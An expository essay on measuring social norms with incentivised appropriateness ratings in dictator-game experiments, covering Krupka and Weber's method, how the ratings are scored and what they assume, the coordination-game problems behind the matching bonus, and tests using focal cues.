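# Measuring social norms by having people rate every choice in a dictator game

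## The dictator game and the kinds of norm

A social norm is a shared understanding within a group about which behaviour is acceptable in a given situation, such as tipping a waiter or giving up a bus seat to an elderly passenger. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, a 2013 paper by the economists Krupka and Weber, introduced a way of measuring norms that is now common in experimental economics. Respondents read about a decision that someone else faces, usually in an experiment called the dictator game, and rate how socially appropriate each available action would be. They earn a bonus when a rating matches the most common answer among the other respondents. Researchers treat the average ratings as the norm. They can collect these ratings easily, but it is much harder to establish what the ratings show about what a group considers right.

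### One decision about ten dollars

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money, such as $10, and chooses how much to give to the other player, the recipient, who has no say in the decision. The players usually do not know each other's identity and play only once, so the recipient cannot retaliate and the dictator gains nothing by making a good impression. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all $10.

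Many dictators give something away. Krupka and Weber ran the game at the end of lecture classes at Carnegie Mellon University. Each dictator took an envelope with ten $1 bills into the hallway, moved any number of bills into a second envelope and dropped the second envelope into a sealed box, so that nobody could connect a gift with a person. Of 52 dictators, 16 gave nothing, 24 gave between $1 and $4, eight gave exactly $5 and four gave more. The average gift was $2.46. These figures are typical. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) cites a survey of earlier experiments in which usually more than 60 percent of dictators gave some money and the average gift was about a fifth of the total.

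Economists first explained the gifts by social preferences, meaning that dictators care about the recipient's payoff as well as their own, or dislike ending up far ahead. In these models, a person's preferences depend only on who ends up with how much. The models therefore imply that a dictator who faces the same possible payoffs will make the same choice, however the experimenter arranges the game.

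### Small changes to the game

Several experiments in the 2000s contradicted that implication. In List's baseline game, both players had $5, and the dictator had another $5 to share in steps of 50 cents. Seventeen of 24 dictators (71 percent) gave something. A second group had the same choices but could also take $1 from the recipient. Only 16 of 46 (35 percent) gave anything, and the median gift fell from $1 to nothing. Dictators could keep the whole $5 in both games, so the new option should not have made keeping it more attractive to someone who cared only about final payoffs. When List let dictators take up to $5, five of 50 gave money, but this comparison is less clean because the range of possible payoffs had doubled.

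For a few years, it was unclear whether a taking option reduces giving. Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) pooled the results of several hundred experimental treatments and reported no statistically significant effect. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) repeated the analysis and confirmed most of it, but found that a taking option reduces giving by a significant and sizeable amount.

Another change lets the dictator leave without the recipient finding out. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked 40 dictators to divide $10 and then, before the recipients had heard of any game, offered each dictator $9 to leave. The recipient would get nothing and would never learn that there had been money to divide. Eleven dictators accepted, nine of whom had just decided to give some money away. Payoffs alone can't explain this, because a selfish dictator could have stayed and kept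 $10, and a kind one could have stayed, kept $9 and given the recipient $1. In a second study, some recipients would never learn where a gift came from, whatever the dictator did, and in that condition only one dictator paid to leave. Dana and colleagues concluded that much giving comes from a wish not to fall short of what the recipient expects. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber later let dictators leave with the full $10. Leaving then gave both people the same payoffs as staying and giving nothing, but average giving still dropped by about half.

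The third change is to hide how the dictator's choice affects the recipient. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let dictators choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the recipient, and $5 each. When dictators could see all the amounts, 74 percent chose the equal division. In the hidden version, a coin flip had determined whether the recipient's two amounts stayed the same or were swapped, and dictators could find out for free by clicking a button. About half did not click. Among the dictators whose options were the original ones, the share choosing $5 each fell to 37 percent. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that some people had just avoided the extra click. They had each dictator open one of two folders, one with the recipient's payoffs and one without, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The share making the equal choice fell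 from 78 to 22 percent. The study had only 54 students, including recipients, so the size of that drop is very uncertain, but its direction agrees with the original result.

### Why the norm needs its own measurement

Each change to the game may also change what people consider acceptable. List suggested that in his own experiment, a different norm applies once taking is possible, and the dictator then has the "moral authority" to give nothing, though he called this interpretation speculative. Dana, Weber and Kuang offered a similar account of hidden information, in which the norm of fairness becomes less binding. In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) found that this account switched between changed norms, available excuses and a weaker feeling of being compelled to give, and left room for other, unnamed causes. They also pointed out that people who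 cannot be held accountable may act selfishly even though the norm has not changed.

All such accounts are circular. A researcher sees gifts fall when taking becomes possible, infers that the norm of sharing has weakened, and then cites the weaker norm as the reason for the fall. But the fall is the only evidence that the norm weakened. If gifts had risen, the same reasoning would have led to the conclusion that the norm had strengthened, so no result could have counted against the explanation. Krupka and Weber complained that economists usually invoke norms in this way, as "post-hoc interpretations" of behaviour that is otherwise hard to explain.

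Behaviour is also a poor guide to norms because different causes can produce the same behaviour. Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, illustrate this with women's employment. Shortly before German reunification, more than 90 percent of East German women were in the labour force, against less than 60 percent in the West, and a difference persists today. Employers in the East may discriminate less, and the East has kept a denser network of day care. Either could produce the difference with no norm involved, though many people take it as proof that the two regions have different norms about working mothers. Similarly, a dictator who keeps $8 of $10 may believe that decency requires giving only $2, or may accept that one ought to give $5 but want the money more.

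To test whether norms guide behaviour, one has to know what the norm is before looking at what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* reports that some authors define a norm as whatever people regularly do, but it finds a purely behavioural account difficult to support. Under that definition, most people could never break a norm. The definition would also rule out the doubt that the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes in *The Grammar of Society*, where sceptics question whether norms guide behaviour because people conform to them only occasionally.

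Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, finds circularity in the common habit of calling the amount a dictator gives "generosity" without explaining what generosity is apart from that amount. Engel does this too. Some circularity is normal when a measurement is new. The early makers of thermometers had no finished concept of temperature to check their instruments against, and they alternated between improving the concept and improving the instruments. Jiménez-Buedo doubts that anything similar is happening with the dictator game, because many researchers use it to test hypotheses about other things, such as discrimination, and take little interest in what the gifts measure.

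Krupka and Weber's remedy was to separate the two kinds of evidence. One group rates the actions without playing the game, and another plays without seeing the ratings. Researchers then use the ratings to judge whether the norm differs between two versions of the game, and the second group's behaviour can contradict a prediction based on those ratings. This removes the circularity but does not by itself establish that norms cause behaviour. Görges and Nosenzo note that a causal claim would also require the norm to shift for some outside reason while other things stay the same.

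### Four meanings of "norm"

"The norm" that raters supply is still ambiguous, because the word can mean several things that don't always agree. The table lists four of them for a dictator who keeps $8 of $10. The last column is an invented case, except for the average, which comes from Krupka and Weber's game.

| Term | Meaning | The dictator who keeps $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive norm | What people usually do | Dictators keep about $7.50 on average, so $8 is nothing unusual |
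| Injunctive norm | A shared view of what one should or should not do | People in the group agree that one should not keep so much |
| Personal opinion | What a respondent thinks is right, whatever others think | "I see nothing wrong with keeping $8" |
| Perceived norm | What a respondent believes most others consider right | "Most people here would find $8 greedy" |

The entries in the table are consistent, because keeping $8 can be common even if most people disapprove of it, as with speeding. Krupka and Weber set out to measure only the injunctive norm, although they accept that the descriptive norm also influences behaviour. Some theories, including Bicchieri's, use the descriptive norm to help explain why people comply.

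Personal opinions and perceived norms are harder to keep apart. Görges and Nosenzo describe a personal opinion as a first-order belief about what is appropriate, and a perceived norm, which other writers call a normative expectation, as a second-order belief, or a belief about what other people believe. Everyone in a room might privately think it fine to keep $8 but believe that all the others would condemn it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. A dictator in that room who wanted approval would give away more than anyone there thought necessary. Görges and Nosenzo hold that injunctive norms rest on second-order beliefs, since someone who wants approval has to work out what others approve of and can ignore their own opinion. On that view, the room has a norm against keeping $8. Someone who takes a norm to be what people sincerely think right would say that the room has no such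 norm and that the people in it are mistaken about what the others think.

### Actions and joint recognition

Krupka and Weber's definition of a norm starts from two features that they take from the social theorist Jon Elster. The first is that norms govern actions, not outcomes. In Elster's words, the simplest norms have the form "Do X, or: Don't do X". Two actions with the same result can therefore fall under different norms, and Krupka and Weber built a pair of games around this possibility. In the give version, the dictator starts with all $10 and ends up with $8 by giving $2. In the take version, which they call the "bully" game, both players start with $5, and the dictator ends up with $8 by taking $3 from the other person. A model based on payoffs alone treats the two acts as identical because the final amounts are the same, but a norm against taking what someone already has applies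 only to the second. Leaving quietly with $10 can likewise fall under a different norm from staying in the game and giving the recipient nothing.

The second feature is joint recognition. Members of the group must recognise together that a dictator should not keep $8, for example, and must expect one another to know this. It is not enough for many people to dislike it individually. Krupka and Weber add that recognition comes in degrees and covers every available action, so a norm is more than a single correct choice. Arriving five minutes late is a small fault when meeting friends at a bar and a serious one at a funeral, even though being on time is best in both cases. Likewise, people may regard the equal split as the best choice in two versions of the dictator game but judge keeping $8 more harshly in one than in the other.

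Joint recognition is also the reason for the bonus. Krupka and Weber reasoned that people trying to match each other's answers will rely on a view they expect to share, and that where a norm exists, it will be that view. Of the 107 people who rated the give version, 51 percent called keeping $8 "somewhat socially inappropriate" and 35 percent "very socially inappropriate". Of the 92 who rated the take version, 55 percent called keeping $8 "very socially inappropriate", the most common answer. The difference is what one would expect if people regard taking as worse than not giving. But the percentages don't show whether respondents chose these answers because they disapproved, because they believed others did, or because they thought those answers were most likely to match.

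## How the rating task is run and scored

The ratings of keeping $8 come from the first of two experiments in Krupka and Weber's 2013 paper. That experiment had 199 respondents, none of whom played the game. Later researchers have mostly kept its procedure while changing the scale, the wording and the size of the bonus.

### The original sessions

Krupka and Weber recruited 115 people in Pittsburgh and 84 at the University of Michigan, all from pools of volunteers for experiments. Everyone received $7 for turning up. Respondents answered on paper in Pittsburgh and on a computer at Michigan, and the two sets of sessions were held years apart.

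The instructions, which Krupka and Weber printed in a 2008 working paper, describe someone called Individual A, who has to choose among several options. Respondents had to judge whether each option was "socially appropriate" and "consistent with moral or proper social behavior", or the opposite. The instructions define socially appropriate behaviour as "behavior that most people agree is the 'correct' or 'ethical' thing to do". They add that if Individual A did something socially inappropriate, someone else might be angry at Individual A. These two explanations usually lead to the same answer, but they can lead to different ones. For example, few people would be angry at a dictator who gave away all $10, but many would hesitate to call it the correct thing to do.

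Respondents practised on a story in which Individual A sees a wallet that someone has left on a coffee shop table and has four choices. The instructions showed how to fill in the sheet for someone who thought that taking the wallet was very inappropriate, leaving it alone somewhat inappropriate, asking the people nearby whether it is theirs somewhat appropriate, and handing it to the manager very appropriate. Because this example uses each of the four possible answers once, it may have suggested to some respondents that they should spread their own ratings across the whole scale, although the instructions did not require this.

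Respondents learned about the bonus only after the example. At the end of the session, the experimenter would draw one situation at random, then one of its actions. Anyone whose rating of that action matched the most common rating in the room would receive an extra $5 in Pittsburgh or $10 in Michigan, and everyone else would get only the $7.

Respondents then read about the dictator game, with Individual A as the dictator and Individual B as the recipient. A table below the description had eleven rows, one for each whole-dollar division. In the give version, the rows ran from "Give $0" to "Give $10". In the take version, they ran from "Take $5", through leaving the money as it was, to "Give $5". Each row also stated how much A and B would end up with. Respondents put one cross in each row, under "very socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially appropriate"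 or "very socially appropriate".

Krupka and Weber chose four categories because fewer would have kept respondents from expressing finer degrees of disapproval, and more might have made it too hard for them to match one another's answers. They left out a neutral category because they expected it to attract people who were only looking for an obvious answer to match.

Each session used only one of the two versions, so nobody could compare the two sheets and exaggerate the difference between giving and taking. Respondents in Pittsburgh then rated four other dictator games from earlier experiments, and those in Michigan rated five. Both sets included Lazear, Malmendier and Weber's game with a free exit. Respondents learned nothing about other people's answers until they had finished.

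### What one rating could earn

The bonus depended on a single rating, drawn at random. A Michigan respondent faced six situations, and the dictator game had eleven actions, so the chance of drawing the rating for "give $2", for example, was 1/6 × 1/11, or 1 in 66. With a $10 bonus, a respondent who was certain to match could expect that rating to earn only $10/66, or about 15 cents. In Pittsburgh, with five situations and a $5 bonus, the figure was about 9 cents.

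The reward for thinking carefully was smaller still, because someone who ticked boxes at random would match the most common answer a quarter of the time. In the give version, an average of 56 percent of respondents chose the most common answer for each action, so a typical respondent matched a little over half the time. In Michigan, the difference between typical and random answers was worth less than 5 cents per rating.

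The bonus, the equipment and the year differed between the two locations, but Krupka and Weber found virtually no difference in the ratings, so they pooled them.

### A norm as a number for every action

Krupka and Weber describe a norm as a function, N, that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of the dictator's K possible actions, a₁ to a_K. The number N(a) expresses how appropriate the group collectively considers action a. It is positive if people jointly recognise the action as something one should do and negative if they jointly recognise it as something one should not do. The further N(a) is from zero, the stronger the judgment. The norm for the give version is thus a set of eleven numbers, called an appropriateness profile.

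The function can also represent a norm that prescribes just one action, such as "split the money equally", by giving the equal split a value of 1 and every other action the same lower value, such as 0. But a dictator who keeps $6 would then violate the norm as much as one who keeps all $10. Kimbrough, Krupka and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of norms and norm-following propensity*, argue that this discards useful information. In their view, the shape of the whole profile defines the norm, because it shows both which action is best and how bad it is to depart from it.

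Whether two situations have the same norm can depend on how a researcher defines a norm. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) had 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rate how appropriate each of the eleven ways to split £10 was. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half read that a person had left the decision to a large language model. The most appropriate split was the same in both cases, but respondents rated the language model's offers as less appropriate. A researcher who recorded only the most appropriate split would therefore conclude that the same norm applied, while comparing the ratings of all eleven splits would show a difference. Niszczota and Antoniou use both ideas, defining the norm as the most common response but identifying the most appropriate split by its average rating.

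Krupka and Weber use the symbol N(a) for both the group's collective judgment and the average rating that they calculate from the answers. They acknowledge that the two are the same only if the group broadly agrees about the actions and respondents use that agreement to match one another's answers.

### From crosses to averages

To calculate an average, Krupka and Weber gave each answer a score. The harshest answer counts as −1 and the most favourable as 1. Between them, "somewhat inappropriate" counts as −1/3 and "somewhat appropriate" as 1/3.

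They explain that these scores are intuitive, because the extreme answers sit at the two ends of the scale, and simple, because the answers are evenly spaced. For "give $2" in the give version, the shares choosing the four answers, from lowest to highest, were 35, 51, 10 and 4 percent. The average is therefore

(0.35 × −1) + (0.51 × −1/3) + (0.10 × 1/3) + (0.04 × 1) = −0.35 − 0.17 + 0.033 + 0.04 ≈ −0.447.

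Krupka and Weber report −0.44, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding. On average, respondents rated "give $2" a little below "somewhat inappropriate".

The next table gives the results for all eleven actions in both versions. The "most common" columns show the answer that would have won the bonus if everyone who rated that version had been in one room. Two minus signs mean "very inappropriate", one minus sign "somewhat inappropriate", one plus sign "somewhat appropriate" and two plus signs "very appropriate".

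| Dictator, recipient | Give version | Average | Most common | Take version | Average | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | −− (82%) | Take $5 | −0.90 | −− (91%) |
| $9, $1 | Give $1 | −0.64 | −− (61%) | Take $4 | −0.83 | −− (82%) |
| $8, $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | − (51%) | Take $3 | −0.67 | −− (55%) |
| $7, $3 | Give $3 | −0.16 | − (62%) | Take $2 | −0.38 | − (53%) |
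| $6, $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | + (61%) | Take $1 | −0.09 | − (46%) |
| $5, $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | ++ (83%) | Leave as is | 0.93 | ++ (89%) |
| $4, $6 | Give $6 | 0.57 | + (50%) | Give $1 | 0.48 | ++ (43%) |
| $3, $7 | Give $7 | 0.42 | + (39%) | Give $2 | 0.31 | + (38%) |
| $2, $8 | Give $8 | 0.32 | ++ (40%) | Give $3 | 0.20 | ++ (36%) |
| $1, $9 | Give $9 | 0.22 | ++ (40%) | Give $4 | 0.10 | ++ (31%) |
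| $0, $10 | Give $10 | 0.18 | ++ (43%) | Give $5 | 0.04 | ++ (38%) |

In both versions, the average rating is lowest for keeping everything, rises to a peak at the equal split, and falls again as the dictator gives away more than half, though respondents agreed with each other much less about those last choices. The versions differ mainly when the dictator ends up with $6 to $9. For each of these amounts, the average is about 0.2 lower when the dictator has to take money to reach it, and each difference is statistically significant at the 1 percent level. The average for ending up with $6 falls from slightly appropriate in the give version to slightly inappropriate in the take version.

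For keeping all $10, the difference is only 0.10 and marginally significant. In the give version, 82 percent of raters chose the lowest category, which left little room for ratings in the take version to be lower. The small difference therefore may not mean that people see giving nothing and taking everything as nearly the same.

Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the task online in January 2024 with a broader sample of Americans, balanced by age, sex and political affiliation. The approximately 150 people who did the original task with a bonus also rated taking as less appropriate than not giving when the dictator ended up with more than half, and their average ratings were close to the original ones. Differences for the equal split and more generous divisions were again not statistically significant.

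### What the scoring assumes

The researchers chose the even spacing between the scores. Respondents only put their answers in order, and never indicated that the step from "very" to "somewhat" inappropriate was as large as the step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate". Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental methods*, a review that Krupka co-wrote, list this among the method's weaknesses. They consider it harmless in tests that depend only on the order of the answers, but not in analyses that treat the scores as real quantities.

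Krupka and Weber's comparison of giving and taking doesn't depend on the spacing between the scores, because they used a rank-sum test, which considers only their order. For the $8 split, more people chose the lowest answer in the take version than in the give version, and more chose one of the two lowest answers (95 percent against 86 percent). The take version would therefore have a lower average under any scoring that kept the four answers in order. The same is true of the $9, $7 and $6 splits.

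The size of the differences can depend on how the ratings are scored. With even spacing, taking lowers the average rating by 0.23 for both the $8 split and the $6 split, which suggests that taking is equally objectionable in both cases. The next table shows these differences recalculated from the published shares under two other scorings.

| Scores for the four answers | Difference at $8, $2 | Difference at $6, $4 |
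|---|---|---|
| −1, −1/3, 1/3, 1 (original) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| −1, −0.1, 0.1, 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| −1, −0.8, 0.8, 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The take version mainly moves people from "somewhat" to "very" inappropriate at $8, and from "somewhat appropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate" at $6. If the line between appropriate and inappropriate matters most to people, as it well might, taking makes about twice as much difference at $6 as at $8. If the gap between mild and extreme judgments is large, taking makes more difference at $8. Researchers can't tell from the ratings alone which scoring is better. The choice matters when they put the averages into a model of behaviour and estimate how much money people would give up for one more unit of appropriateness.

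Averaging also assumes that different people mean the same thing by the same answer. One respondent may reserve "very inappropriate" for theft, while another uses it for bad manners. The bonus should reduce this problem, because it gives respondents a reason to use the labels as others do. It can't help in the same way across situations, since respondents only have to match people rating the same one. Charness and colleagues warn that the distance between "very appropriate" and "very inappropriate" may mean something different when more money is at stake. A score of −0.8 may not reflect the same disapproval for keeping $10 as for keeping $1,000.

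It is also hard to judge how strongly people agree when an action's average rating is near either end of the scale. An average near 1 means that almost everyone chose the top answer, so the ratings cannot vary much. On a scale from −1 to 1, the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, can be as high as 1 when the average is 0, but no higher than about 0.37 when the average is 0.93, as it is for the equal split in the take version. Charness and colleagues point out that low variation can therefore come from the scale's design as well as from a shared norm. They know of no study that has corrected for this.

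Finally, respondents earned money for matching the most common answer, but the profile consists of averages. Both the most common answer and the median are harsher in the take version than in the give version for only two of the five splits that favour the dictator, $8 and $6. The average is lower in the take version for all five, because it also reflects shifts toward harsher answers that don't change which answer is most common. At $7, for example, "somewhat inappropriate" was the most common answer in both versions, but the share choosing "very inappropriate" rose from 8 percent in the give version to 28 percent in the take version.

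This sensitivity is useful, but it makes an average harder to interpret. If all respondents had chosen the same rating for each action, every average would be exactly −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. The average for "give $2" is −0.44 because nearly half of the respondents did not choose the most common rating. Some of them may have judged the action differently, and others may have guessed wrongly what the rest of the room would choose. Krupka and Weber checked that their analysis of behaviour gives similar results with medians, so their main conclusions do not depend on using averages.

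The published shares also don't show exactly which answers earned money. Respondents had to match the most common answer in their own session, and the Pittsburgh participants drew identity numbers from 1 to 20, which suggests sessions of no more than 20 people. In a group that small, the winning answer can easily differ from the most common answer among everyone who rated that version, especially for actions on which opinion is split.

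### Six-point scales and other displays

Some later studies replaced the four answers with six to capture finer distinctions between the extremes. Kimbrough and colleagues gave 1,468 pupils aged 11 to 15, in and around Belfast and in Bogotá, a scale that ran from "extremely socially inappropriate" to "extremely socially appropriate". They still reported averages between −1 and 1, but these can't be compared directly with the original ones, because moving up by one answer adds 0.4 on the six-point scale and about 0.67 on the four-point scale. "Very socially appropriate" scores 1 on the original scale, where it is the top answer, but 0.6 on the six-point scale, where it is second. The pupils on average considered the equal split "very socially appropriate", so their lower score for it does not show that they valued equality less than Krupka and Weber's respondents.

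Other six-point scales keep "very" as the end point. *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games* uses one for a game in which each group member decides how much to pay into a common pot. Participants rated only five of the possible contributions in each of three situations, because the researchers worried that a longer list would bore participants into answering at random. The resulting profile therefore has no ratings for the amounts in between.

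How researchers display the actions may also affect the ratings. The original sheet listed all eleven in order, so respondents could compare each action with the ones next to it. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, showed the actions one at a time and in random order to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The equal split still had the highest average rating, but the averages ranged only from −0.10 to 0.56, compared with about −0.80 to 0.90 typically found in other studies.

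König-Kersting's study differs from the original in both its display and its respondents, so it is hard to tell which difference flattened the profile. Moving the task online cannot fully explain the change, because Huffman and colleagues also worked online and came close to the original averages. Nor can random ticking by some respondents, which would shrink both ends of the profile by the same proportion. Here the low end nearly disappeared, while the high end lost only about a third. Because the averages depend on how and with whom a researcher runs the task, comparing two situations within one study is safer than comparing a single number across studies.

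### Other wordings and bonuses

The original instructions asked people for their own opinions and then paid them for matching other people's answers. Some researchers have removed this conflict by changing the question. *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, for example, asked participants what they thought the majority would consider socially appropriate. König-Kersting also found that some studies remind respondents of the bonus at every rating, while others mention it only in the opening instructions.

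Using a word other than "appropriate" in the question could change the profile of ratings. Micheli, Negrini and colleagues (2022), in *Brain stimulation reveals distinct motives underlying reciprocal punishment and reward*, asked 33 participants to judge the same five divisions of money twice, once for fairness and once for social appropriateness, with a bonus for the appropriateness judgment. A division can be unfair but still socially appropriate, for example if people think someone who has been lucky may keep most of the winnings.

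Researchers do not always agree on what to call the result. Krupka and Weber designed the task to measure an injunctive norm, but Micheli and colleagues write that they used it to elicit a "descriptive social norm", and Niszczota and Antoniou also describe the method as suited to descriptive norms. This may just be loose usage, since people in both studies rated how appropriate each action was and did not estimate how often dictators choose it. But the label could easily mislead readers about what respondents did.

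Bonuses vary more than the scales do. The table shows the most a respondent could earn on average from a single rating of a dictator's action, assuming the respondent was certain to match.

| Study | Answers | Bonus | Ratings that could decide it | Most per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krupka and Weber, Pittsburgh | 4 | $5 | 11 actions, 5 situations | 9 cents |
| Krupka and Weber, Michigan | 4 | $10 | 11 actions, 6 situations | 15 cents |
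| König-Kersting | 4 | $0.75 | 11 actions | 7 cents |
| Huffman and colleagues | 4 | $2 | 11 actions | 18 cents |
| Kimbrough and colleagues, Northern Ireland | 6 | £10 | 11 actions, 2 surveys | 45 pence |
| Niszczota and Antoniou | 4 | £0.50 | 11 actions | 5 pence |

The advertised bonus is a poor guide to how much each rating is worth. Huffman and colleagues offered a fifth of the Michigan bonus, but each rating was worth slightly more because their respondents rated only one situation. Charness and colleagues advise researchers to make the bonus "large enough", but say there has been little research on what size is sufficient.

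## What the matching bonus rewards

Respondents earn the bonus if they give the modal rating, meaning the most common one, even if their rating is not sincere or well informed. Krupka and Weber expected people who were trying to match each other to rely on the norm, but whether they do depends on what they expect of one another.

### A game with millions of solutions

Consider a respondent in Michigan who is rating "give $2". For each of the four answers, she has some idea of the chance, p, that it will be the modal answer. The chance that the experimenter draws this rating is 1 in 66, so an answer earns her, on average,

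1/66 × p × $10.

Only p differs between the four answers, so she does best by ticking the one with the highest p. Her own opinion of the action is not in the formula, so it matters only if it helps her predict what others will tick.

Her cross also doesn't show how sure she is. Someone who gives "somewhat inappropriate" a 40 percent chance and each of the other answers 20 percent will tick the same box as someone who is 95 percent sure. Schmidt (2019), in *Identifying the Ranking of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, proposed letting respondents spread points over several answers, which shows how they rank all the answers by likelihood.

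Economists call this kind of task a pure coordination game, because everyone wants to match and nobody gains from matching on one answer rather than another. An equilibrium of the game is a set of answers in which no respondent could earn more by changing only their own. If everyone else ticks "very appropriate" for keeping all the money, a respondent who ticks anything else loses the bonus, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to tick "very appropriate". The same is true of the other three answers. With eleven actions, there are 4¹¹, or 4,194,304, ways for all respondents to fill in the sheet identically, and each is an equilibrium that pays everyone the full bonus.

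Respondents can even gain by agreeing on an answer that has nothing to do with the norm. In Krupka and Weber's give version, the ratings of "give $7" were widely spread, and only 39 percent of respondents chose the most common one, "somewhat appropriate". If 100 people in one room answered in these proportions and the experimenter drew this rating for a $10 bonus, 39 people would win and the average bonus would be $3.90. If all 100 instead ticked "very inappropriate", because it is the first column on the sheet and they all expected the others to choose it, everyone would win $10. Anyone who did not know in advance whether they would be among the 39 winners would prefer this outcome, even though only 1 percent of the original respondents called a $7 gift very inappropriate. The average rating would be −1, and a researcher who took it for the norm would wrongly conclude that everyone in the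 group considers a $7 gift very inappropriate.

The 100 people can't talk to each other, so they need some other reason to expect the same answer. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). When he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they hadn't agreed on a place or time, many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Both the place and the hour stood out, and people expected them to stand out to others, even though neither was better than the alternatives. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. Krupka and Weber intended the norm to be the focal point of the rating task. It is an obvious candidate because their instructions repeatedly mention proper and socially appropriate behaviour, but a column at the edge of the sheet is an obvious candidate too.

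### From matching answers to a norm

Krupka and Weber read the ratings as a norm on two conditions, that people broadly agree and that they use this agreement to match. These conditions rest on unstated assumptions, and the full inference needs five premises.

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The group shares a judgement about the action | Respondents still have to tick a box, so the researcher gets an average with no norm behind it |
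| Respondents know what that judgement is | They may agree on a mistaken idea of what the group thinks |
| They use it to choose their answers | The ratings reflect something else, such as personal opinions |
| No other cue stands out more | The ratings move towards whichever answer the cue suggests |
| They expect others to use the shared judgement too | Even someone who is sure of the norm earns more by ticking what the others will tick |

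A lack of shared judgement is one of the easier failures to detect, because the answers usually scatter. Of the people who rated "give $10" in the give version, 43 percent chose the highest answer and 26 percent the lowest. The average of 0.18 suggests mild approval, but most chose one of the two extremes. A mistaken idea of what the group thinks, or a strong rival cue, could produce ratings as uniform as those from a real norm, so close agreement does not prove that the other premises hold.

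By Görges and Nosenzo's definition, a norm is based on what people believe others approve of, so the task succeeds when it records that belief, even if the belief is wrong.

### Guesses about guesses

The instructions ask respondents what most people consider correct, but the bonus depends on matching what other respondents tick, and those respondents are guessing too. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021) point out in *Law and Norms* that this makes it unclear which belief the task measures. A respondent might report what she thinks others consider appropriate. But if she expects the others to be guessing as well, she should report what she thinks they believe people consider appropriate. They may have made the same adjustment, which gives her a reason to go a step further, and this can continue indefinitely.

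The extra steps do no harm when they all lead to the same answer. If everyone thinks that keeping all $10 is very inappropriate, and knows that the others think so too, a respondent arrives at "very inappropriate" however many steps she takes. The steps can lead to different answers when she is unsure at any of them. Suppose she is certain that most people consider "give $3" somewhat inappropriate, but sees a 60 percent chance that most of the room will tick the last column in every row. Ticking "somewhat inappropriate" then gives her at most a 40 percent chance of matching, so she should tick the last column. She can do so without believing that anyone approves of giving $3. She doesn't even have to believe that the others find the last column attractive, if she thinks that they suspect one another of choosing it.

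Lane and colleagues answer that few respondents are likely to reason this far. The instructions are so full of the language of norms that respondents probably think first of what others consider appropriate, and those looking for a focal point may stop there. This is plausible for an action that nearly everyone condemns, but less convincing for "give $4", which 61 percent of Krupka and Weber's respondents called somewhat appropriate and 30 percent somewhat inappropriate. A respondent has more reason to wonder how others will rate that choice.

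Researchers can avoid the chain by using a two-step method. One group gives personal opinions without a bonus, and a second group earns money for guessing the first group's most common answer. The first group has nobody to match, so the guessing stops after one step. But Lane and colleagues note that if the first group answers carelessly or dishonestly, the second group earns money for predicting those answers.

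### Happy faces on the rating scale

The most direct way to test whether respondents rely on the norm is to give them something else to match on. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, did this with four coloured faces, from a dark red frown to a dark green smile, that airports use to collect feedback. They first checked that people would use the faces to match, in a pilot with 252 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant chose one face and earned $2 if it was the most popular choice. When all the faces were the same size, 78 percent chose the dark green smile, and some explained that a happy face went naturally with winning money. When the dark green smile was slightly larger than the others, 88 percent chose it. In a separate pilot, 84 percent of those who saw the larger smile said that it stood out most, compared with 32 percent of those who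 saw faces of equal size.

In the main experiment, 773 other workers rated the eleven divisions of $10 in the give version, with a $2 bonus for matching. One group saw only the usual labels. A second group also saw equal-sized faces above the labels, with the green smile above "very socially appropriate", and a third saw the same faces with the green smile enlarged. Anyone who cared only about matching and expected others to follow the smile would have ticked "very socially appropriate" in every row, including the row for giving nothing. The table shows the percentage of each group who chose that answer.

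| Dictator gives | Labels only | Equal faces | Larger smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| $2 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| $4 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| $5 | 86 | 81 | 80 |
| $6 | 56 | 58 | 57 |
| $7 | 40 | 54 | 49 |
| $8 | 38 | 54 | 53 |
| $9 | 37 | 52 | 49 |
| $10 | 37 | 53 | 52 |

The faces made no detectable difference to how people rated gifts of up to half the money. Most people had chosen the smile when matching was their only guide, but it led almost nobody to approve of giving nothing. The study was large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, so any distortion it missed was probably small.

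For gifts of $8 or more, both sets of faces significantly raised the share choosing "very appropriate", by 12 to 16 percentage points. For $7, only the equal faces did. Fallucchi and Nosenzo call this distortion small, and for most choices the full distributions of answers did not differ significantly. But where opinion is unsettled, the faces can shift an average rating by at least as much as the differences that researchers use the task to find. Calculated from the published shares, the average for giving away all $10 was about 0.05 with labels only, 0.25 with equal faces and 0.31 with the larger smile. Krupka and Weber's differences between the giving and taking versions of the game were about 0.2.

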